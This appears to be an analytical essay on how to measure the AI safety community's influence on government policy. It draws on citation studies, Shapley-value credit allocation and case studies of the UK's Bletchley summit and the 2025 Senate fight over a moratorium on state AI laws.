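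Self-citation was common but very concentrated. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work, but just 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues don't name them, so it isn't known whether any belong to the AI safety community. Their method detects self-citation more reliably in research articles than on websites, so it may overstate how much universities cite themselves compared with think tanks that publish reports online.

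These 38 show why self-citations must be excluded from the count. Comments are posted on a government website, so a careless search by web address could count a group's references to its own reports as citations by the government.

Like Stanford HAI's count of congressional witnesses, the study sorts people by employer, so it can't separate the AI safety community's comments from everyone else's.

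Most importantly, the study measures the evidence that people offered to regulators, not the evidence that regulators used. Tran and colleagues say they don't know what effect the citations had. Many of the dockets have not led to a final rule that could be compared with the comments.

### Why officials cite advice they don't follow

Bornmann and colleagues borrow a distinction between three uses of research in policy. Officials may use a finding directly in a decision, absorb an idea that changes their thinking over several years, or pick a result to support an argument they were already making. A footnote looks the same whether the research informed a decision or supported an existing argument, and an idea absorbed over years may have no footnote.

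Agencies also have reason to cite the comments they receive because the law requires them to respond. Courts long treated a failure to answer comments as a sign that a rule might be arbitrary. About a decade ago the Supreme Court described answering them as a procedural duty in itself, according to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to cite an objection and explain why it disagrees.

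In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 to test what these citations lead to. When an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

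If he is right, measuring influence by share of agency citations is biased towards whoever can afford to sue. Suppose an agency cites companies' comments 90 times and a safety group's 10 times, giving the group 10% of the citations. If a third of the company citations and half of the group's come with a change in the text, the group has 5 of the 35 citations linked to changes, or 14%. With the rates reversed, it would have about 7%. We can't tell these cases apart from citation counts alone. Even a citation that comes with a change doesn't prove influence, since the agency may have planned the change anyway.

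The rate of change also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. The share was over half for requests for clearer wording, but much lower for requests for a different policy. Agencies replied in most detail to comments about a rule's legal basis, yet rarely changed policy in response. So if a final rule discusses a safety group's legal argument at length, the agency may well have rejected it.

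*Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) uses citations to measure how responsive an agency is. It examines comments from members of Congress on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The commission cited higher-quality comments more often, while comments from committee chairs and members of the majority party had no advantage. This is encouraging for a community whose main asset is expertise, but Love's result casts doubt on citations as a measure of responsiveness. The commission may have cited the best comments because they were the hardest to leave unanswered.

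These studies cover rules on every subject, while much of what American agencies have published on AI is guidance or reports. An agency writing a voluntary guide probably has less need to protect itself in court, so a citation there may be a better sign that the agency found the work useful, although the guide is not binding.

### From one document to the next

An idea can also pass through several documents before it reaches a law, and the reference to its source can be lost along the way. For climate policy, Bornmann and colleagues propose a chain in which scientific assessments lead to briefs for policymakers, then to government reports, and then to legislation. They cite earlier work on COVID-19 which found that national governments took in science largely through intergovernmental bodies such as the World Health Organization. If AI policy works in a similar way, an official who relies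 on a safety paper may cite only the international report that described it.

One could also count indirect citations, where a government document cites a report that cites the paper. But if a report has hundreds of references, this would credit all of them, including works cited only in disagreement. Lee and Yoon tried something similar for physics. They separated a paper's visibility, the number of policy documents that cite it, from the influence of those documents, which they measured by how often other policy documents cite them. Broad, interdisciplinary physics was highly visible, but documents that cited it weren't cited significantly more themselves. Documents that cited work in a category dominated by geophysics and astronomy had about 24% more citations, which Lee and Yoon attributed to the political importance of climate change. This measure of influence is still a citation count,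 and doesn't show that a policy would have been different without the paper.

### Citations that depend on party

In the United States, a group's citation share may also depend on who is in power. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) covers the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, only 5% of those papers were cited by both partisan sides. The figure is for science in general, so the overlap on AI could differ.

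A change of majority could therefore change the community's share of citations by itself. Suppose the community's work makes up 12% of the AI citations in documents from Democratic committees and 4% in those from Republican ones. If 70% of all AI citations come from Democratic committees, the community's share is 9.6%. If an election cuts that 70% to 30%, the community's share falls by a third, to 6.4%, even though neither party has changed its opinion of the community's work. Researchers should calculate the share separately for each party's documents before they interpret a trend.

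Comparing Republican and Democratic documents could also test Leicht's claim that people had come to associate AI safety with Biden-era regulation. If he is right, the safety community's share of citations should fall after 2023 in Republican documents but hold up in Democratic ones. Citations from both parties would be a better sign of broad credibility than the same number from one party, though the two parties might be citing the work for opposite purposes.

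### Has anyone measured the safety community?

No published study appears to isolate government citations to the AI safety community's work. The closest research on AI policy citations is about preprints, and it may not concern governments at all. Tran and colleagues compare their 42% with Suh and Byrne's (2025) finding that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Those documents may be academic papers, as they were in an earlier study with the same lead author, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025). That study searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "AI" and "policy", and counted the papers that cited at least one preprint on arXiv, the main site for AI preprints. Its data had 6,252 records from the United States, 6,165 from Europe and 1,045 from South Korea.

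If Suh and Byrne worked in the same way, the 40% reflects what academics cite in their own papers. The search terms may also have picked up papers unrelated to government, because in AI "policy" can mean the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Researchers who write about policies in this sense cite arXiv very often.

Suh and colleagues say that America's AI Risk Management Framework and South Korea's AI ethics guidelines cite preprints, while the EU still relies heavily on peer-reviewed work in its formal regulatory texts. A safety group that publishes mostly preprints might therefore have a lower citation share in EU documents than in American ones simply because citation customs differ.

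The 40 dockets would be a good place to start a count, because each led to a government response. A researcher could read the comments to find those from the AI safety community, list the works they cite, and check which of those works appear in the response. Doing the same for companies and other groups would show whose citations agencies repeated most often. The researcher would also have to read the passages around the citations, since an agency may have cited a safety paper only to explain why it was not following the paper's advice.

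## How can the community's influence be told apart from change that would have happened anyway?

Citations of the community's papers, posts filled by its members and clauses that match its proposals show that the community was present when a policy changed. All three can increase even if the community has no influence. Officials may invite a group's staff in because they already agree with the group. Several groups may ask for the same rule, so the result would be the same without any one of them. Or an event may force a government to act, and whichever group has a proposal ready then looks influential.

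Political scientists face the same problem when they study farm lobbies and oil companies. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews their methods and explains why influence is hard to measure. A group can lobby officials, campaign in public or help to choose who holds office, and businesses can affect decisions simply because officials fear that they will invest elsewhere. A group that loses may still have had influence if it prevented a worse defeat.

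### Following a decision step by step

Process tracing means trying to establish every link between a group's effort and the final decision. The researcher finds out what the group wanted, whom it approached, how those people responded and how satisfied the group was with the result. One of Dür's examples is a 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act. Its evidence was that the Round Table had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that it was active just as European integration sped up. But we would expect much the same evidence if governments already wanted a single market and welcomed business support.

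Better evidence is something that would be surprising if the group had made no difference, such as a draft law that repeats a mistake found elsewhere only in the group's memo, or an official's notes that record a change of plan on the afternoon the official met the group. Researchers rarely find anything so clear. If the lobbying took place in private, they may find a gap in the chain of events and wrongly conclude that the group had no influence. They also have no agreed measure of influence. In a case that Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum fiercely opposed a European fund for compensating victims of oil spills and stopped it, yet the case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

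Process tracing suits a single important decision, because the researcher can learn enough about it to test rival explanations. It takes too much work to use on hundreds of decisions, and researchers tend to pick the most contentious ones.

### Asking the people involved

Researchers can survey groups about their own achievements or each other's, or survey outside experts. Surveys are cheap, and the answers can cover every route to influence, including those that leave no documents. However, as Dür stresses, surveys measure what people believe about influence.

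Groups have a reason to exaggerate their own influence, since members and donors want results. Their opponents also have a reason to exaggerate it, because portraying a group as powerful can provoke a backlash against it. In European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "new age ideologues" with growing influence over American policy. Part of its evidence was a report, paid for by the State Department, that recommended possible jail time for unauthorised AI development but did not set policy.

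Some people play down their influence to avoid provoking a counter-lobby or, if they are officials, to look independent. When critics attacked what they called a "doomer industrial complex", Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI poses unprecedented risks. If those leaders would have held that view anyway, Open Philanthropy's grants changed less than the critics feared, which is what a funder under attack would want people to think.

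A group's supporters and opponents may agree that it is powerful without either having good evidence. Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when an advocate says that a celebrated win was mostly someone else's work.

### Comparing cases with and without the group

Suppose a safety group opens offices in four states, and legislators there go from introducing two frontier AI bills a year to seven. In four similar states without an office, the number rises from two to five. That increase of three is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the group's estimated effect is two of the five additional bills a year.

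This works only if the eight states would otherwise have followed similar trends. The group probably chose states whose legislators were already interested, in which case even an estimate of two is too high. But if legislators in the other four states copied bills that the group had helped to write, the comparison would understate its influence. Both problems are serious for AI, because there are few laws on frontier AI and New York amended its own to match California's.

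Dür recommends combining methods, because their errors differ. Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, while preference attainment, which scores a law against a group's requests, tends to overestimate it. Together they can give rough lower and upper bounds. But combining methods takes time, so researchers can study fewer cases, and there is no rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

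### Dividing the credit for a joint win

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without each group, we would still have to decide how to divide credit among allies. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would have had it with only one of them. Judged by what would have happened without him, neither made any difference. But if a bill needs the support of three groups, each can claim the whole win by the same test. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses cases like these to argue for using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, instead.

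The Shapley value imagines the groups joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order:

Shapley value of a group = average, over all orders, of (value once it has joined − value just before)

Suppose safety groups, child-safety groups and conservative campaigners all oppose a clause in a federal bill. The table gives made-up probabilities that the Senate will remove the clause.

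| Who campaigns | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% |
| Safety groups only | 10% |
| Child-safety groups only | 20% |
| Conservatives only | 40% |
| Safety and child-safety groups | 20% |
| Safety groups and conservatives | 60% |
| Child-safety groups and conservatives | 70% |
| All of them | 90% |

Three groups can join in six orders, and each order gives a different split of the 80 points that they add together.

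| Order of joining | Safety groups add | Child-safety groups add | Conservatives add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, child safety, conservatives | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Safety, conservatives, child safety | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Child safety, safety, conservatives | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Child safety, conservatives, safety | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Conservatives, safety, child safety | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Conservatives, child safety, safety | 20 | 30 | 30 |
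| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **20** | **50** |

If we instead credit each group with the difference its absence would have made, the groups get 20, 30 and 70 points. A donor who added these up would get 120, which overstates the groups' combined effect by 50%. Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal credit to groups that contribute equally, and give none to a group that never changes anything. Sempere notes that a few such properties are enough to determine the formula.

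The Shapley value can still mislead a donor who is deciding what to do next. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. The simple test credits each donor with all 15 units of the joint project, so both choose it, although separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, which favors the better plan. But if the first donor has already paid into the joint project and can't withdraw, the second does more good by completing it, and the simple test correctly shows that this adds 15 units instead of 10.

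The result also depends on how one groups the participants. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders help an Indian state to vaccinate more people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten bodies that are all necessary. In the same way, listing Republican governors, podcasters and think tanks separately could shrink the safety groups' credit. Finally, the calculation needs the probability of the outcome under every combination of groups. Three groups have eight combinations, only one of which actually happened.

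### Who brought about the Bletchley summit and the British institute?

A good first test is Leicht's claim that safety advocates' meetings with Rishi Sunak led to the British institute. He also credits those meetings with the Bletchley Park summit and the institutes other countries set up later. The dates come from the New Statesman, Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

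| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A white paper calls for light-touch regulation |
| April | The government creates the AI Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| June | Sunak announces a summit after hundreds of scientists and executives sign a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI"; Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
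| September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the most obvious rival explanation. It made AI urgent for politicians everywhere, and without it a summit in 2023 would have been unlikely. But ChatGPT reached every G7 country, and Britain's government was the first of the seven to build a team to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, so something particular to Britain must explain why it acted first.

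The British government's own ambitions might well have led it to hold some kind of AI summit without any advice from the community. It wanted to attract AI companies with light regulation while making Britain a world leader on AI rules, as New Statesman reported during the summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill praised the prime minister for attempting global leadership. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill listed the American vice president and the president of the European Commission among the guests he had secured. But these ambitions don't explain why the summit was about catastrophic risk, since a summit on jobs or investment would also have made the host look good.

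Public warnings explain the subject better. New Statesman reported that the government began to brief a harder line after the scientists' warnings and the panic about ChatGPT. The extinction statement came too late to explain the taskforce, but an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had appeared in March. These warnings were not wholly separate from the community's influence, because two community groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the March letter and the extinction statement respectively. The scientists who signed, however, had their own reasons and far more standing with the public than those groups.

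The community's influence is just as hard to separate from company lobbying. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to New Statesman (2026). That briefing counts as safety advocacy if the community includes company staff who worry about catastrophe, and as industry access if it doesn't. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms, helped to design the taskforce in the spring, TIME reports. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. The resulting institute also suited the companies. In 2026 it still had no regulatory power, and its researchers did not receive information about how companies trained their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

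Later summits provide a comparison. The Paris summit of February 2025 was officially part of the same series but had become the AI Action Summit, and Vice President Vance disavowed the theme of safety there. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI as possible reasons for the change. The community had more staff by then than in 2023, so its size can't have decided the agenda. But the host, the year and several governments had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much the advocates mattered when a prime minister was willing to listen.

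The evidence suggests that Britain would probably have held some AI event and set up some AI unit anyway, and that the community had more effect on their focus. To illustrate with guesses, the community might have raised the chance of a summit from 80% to 90%, and the chance that a summit would focus on catastrophic risk from 25% to 70%. Government papers from April to September would be the best check. If the taskforce's instructions changed from building British AI to testing for dangers, those papers should show who proposed the change.

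### Did the community defeat the moratorium on state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. California alone had 20 such laws and 30 more proposals at stake, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

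That margin is a poor measure of the strength of the opposition. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, by a safety writer, accepts a moratorium supporter's account that senators voted together to save face once the clause was certain to fail. The one dissenter was voting against every amendment on principle. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans. With all Democrats opposed, four would be enough to defeat the clause, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained before the vote. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most likely fourth, and on Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with the clause's champion, Ted Cruz. The compromise cut the ban to five years and was meant to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of creators'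 likenesses.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes what happened next. Late that night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. On Monday several advocacy groups passed it to the Senate leadership. Steve Bannon and another conservative activist, Mike Davis, were reportedly calling Blackburn's office at the same time. That evening she abandoned the deal.

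Accounts of the moratorium's defeat credit different groups. Dallas Express quoted Davis as saying that Google and Meta "had AI amnesty in the bag" until his organisation and Bannon's programme "sprang into action". Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* credited a "massive coalition", including its own members, who had called their senators. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* put most weight on conservatives and quoted Adam Thierer, who first proposed a moratorium, calling hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor".

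Transformer, an AI policy publication sympathetic to the safety side, gives LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation a lot of credit, because Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. But it calls the result a victory for anti-tech groups, and thinks a moratorium limited to rules on extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would probably have passed. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* agrees that the decisive opponents hardly mentioned catastrophe. Both accounts are more credible than Davis's because they come from people who would have liked to report a triumph for AI safety.

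There was some mention of catastrophic risk, though. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that Bannon warned about runaway AI on his podcast that June, citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. If he got the idea from the heads of AI companies, the community influenced him only indirectly, if at all.

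The coalition against the moratorium would have existed without the AI safety community. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, and Demand Progress, a technology policy group, had organised more than 140 civil society organisations. The community is more likely to have made a difference on the last day. Blackburn said that the "current language" was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, which matches LawAI's objection more closely than Davis's general attack on "amnesty", and few groups could have analysed new legal text overnight. But LawAI's analysis is known to have gone to the Senate leadership, whereas Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Somebody in a child-safety group might also have found the same flaw.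 Two more Republicans had voiced doubts, so the fourth vote could have come from someone else.

I think the community's influence was similar to that in the invented example, where the clause had a 70% chance of falling without the safety groups and a 90% chance with them. The groups mattered, but they were probably not necessary, and they could have done almost nothing alone.

The win was also temporary. UnHerd (2025) reported that by November industry lobbyists and the Trump administration were trying to put the same moratorium into a defence bill. One could count the July vote as a delay of several months, though SB 53 became law in that time.

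### Influence that leaves no record

The public record of votes and laws leaves out proposals that were dropped early. Suppose legislators in a state think of ten AI bills, drop six because they expect a fight with the industry, and introduce four, of which two pass. The record would show the industry stopping half of the bills, although it actually stopped eight of the ten.

A political consultant told Obsolete that the push for federal preemption was originally meant to make state lawmakers wonder whether their bills would survive. The consultant thought it had failed, since New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June. But New York is the state where one would expect it to fail, and lawmakers elsewhere who quietly gave up on a bill would not be counted.

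Officials can also give way before anyone asks. Dür gives the example of the European Commission, which probably takes the likely reaction of farm lobbies into account before it proposes agricultural reform. A researcher who saw little lobbying might think that the farmers had no influence. Groups may also hide what they want. One lobbyist told Obsolete that the big technology companies all wanted the moratorium but avoided asking for it directly, in case they looked greedy. Preference attainment would then score them against requests more modest than what they wanted.

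Influence also goes unrecorded when it weakens a proposal before a vote. Before the Senate defeated the moratorium, its supporters had limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. If the five-year version had then passed, scorecards would have shown a loss for the opponents, even though they had halved the original ten-year length.

These blind spots probably hide company influence most, because officials worry about where firms will invest, while few worry about displeasing a safety nonprofit. The community's share of recorded wins may therefore overstate its share of influence. Researchers can recover some of the missing cases by asking legislators which bills they considered and dropped, and by comparing early drafts with the versions introduced.

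### When funders reward the measure

An indicator that once tracked influence can stop doing so when money depends on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a group holds 20 meetings a year, each with a different undecided official, and one official in five, or four in total, changes position as a result. A donor notices that the meetings seem to work and starts paying the group for each one. The next year the group holds 60 meetings, but 50 are with officials who already agree, because those are easier to arrange. Two of the ten undecided officials change position, so the group's influence has halved even though it held three times as many meetings.

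Other indicators are as easy to inflate. A group can place fellows in offices that have little to do with AI, or offer legislators a model clause so mild that nobody objects to it. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who believe in their work will do more of what their funder praises. A few donors supply most of this community's money, so one large funder's choice of measure can change what dozens of groups do.

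Leicht warned of a version of this in 2025. He thought safety groups would be tempted by quick wins, such as strong safety language in a state bill, partly to show funders an achievement. If an unpopular part of such a bill later made headlines, opponents could blame the safety movement, making its next campaign harder. A count of laws passed would still record the bill as progress.

Donors can limit the damage by not announcing in advance what they will count. At the end of each year, they could pick a few decisions at random, including some that the group lost or ignored, and pay an outsider to trace them. They could also ask the group to write down, before a vote, what it expects to happen with and without its campaign. Those forecasts would be guesses, but the group would make them before it knew whether it could claim credit for the result.
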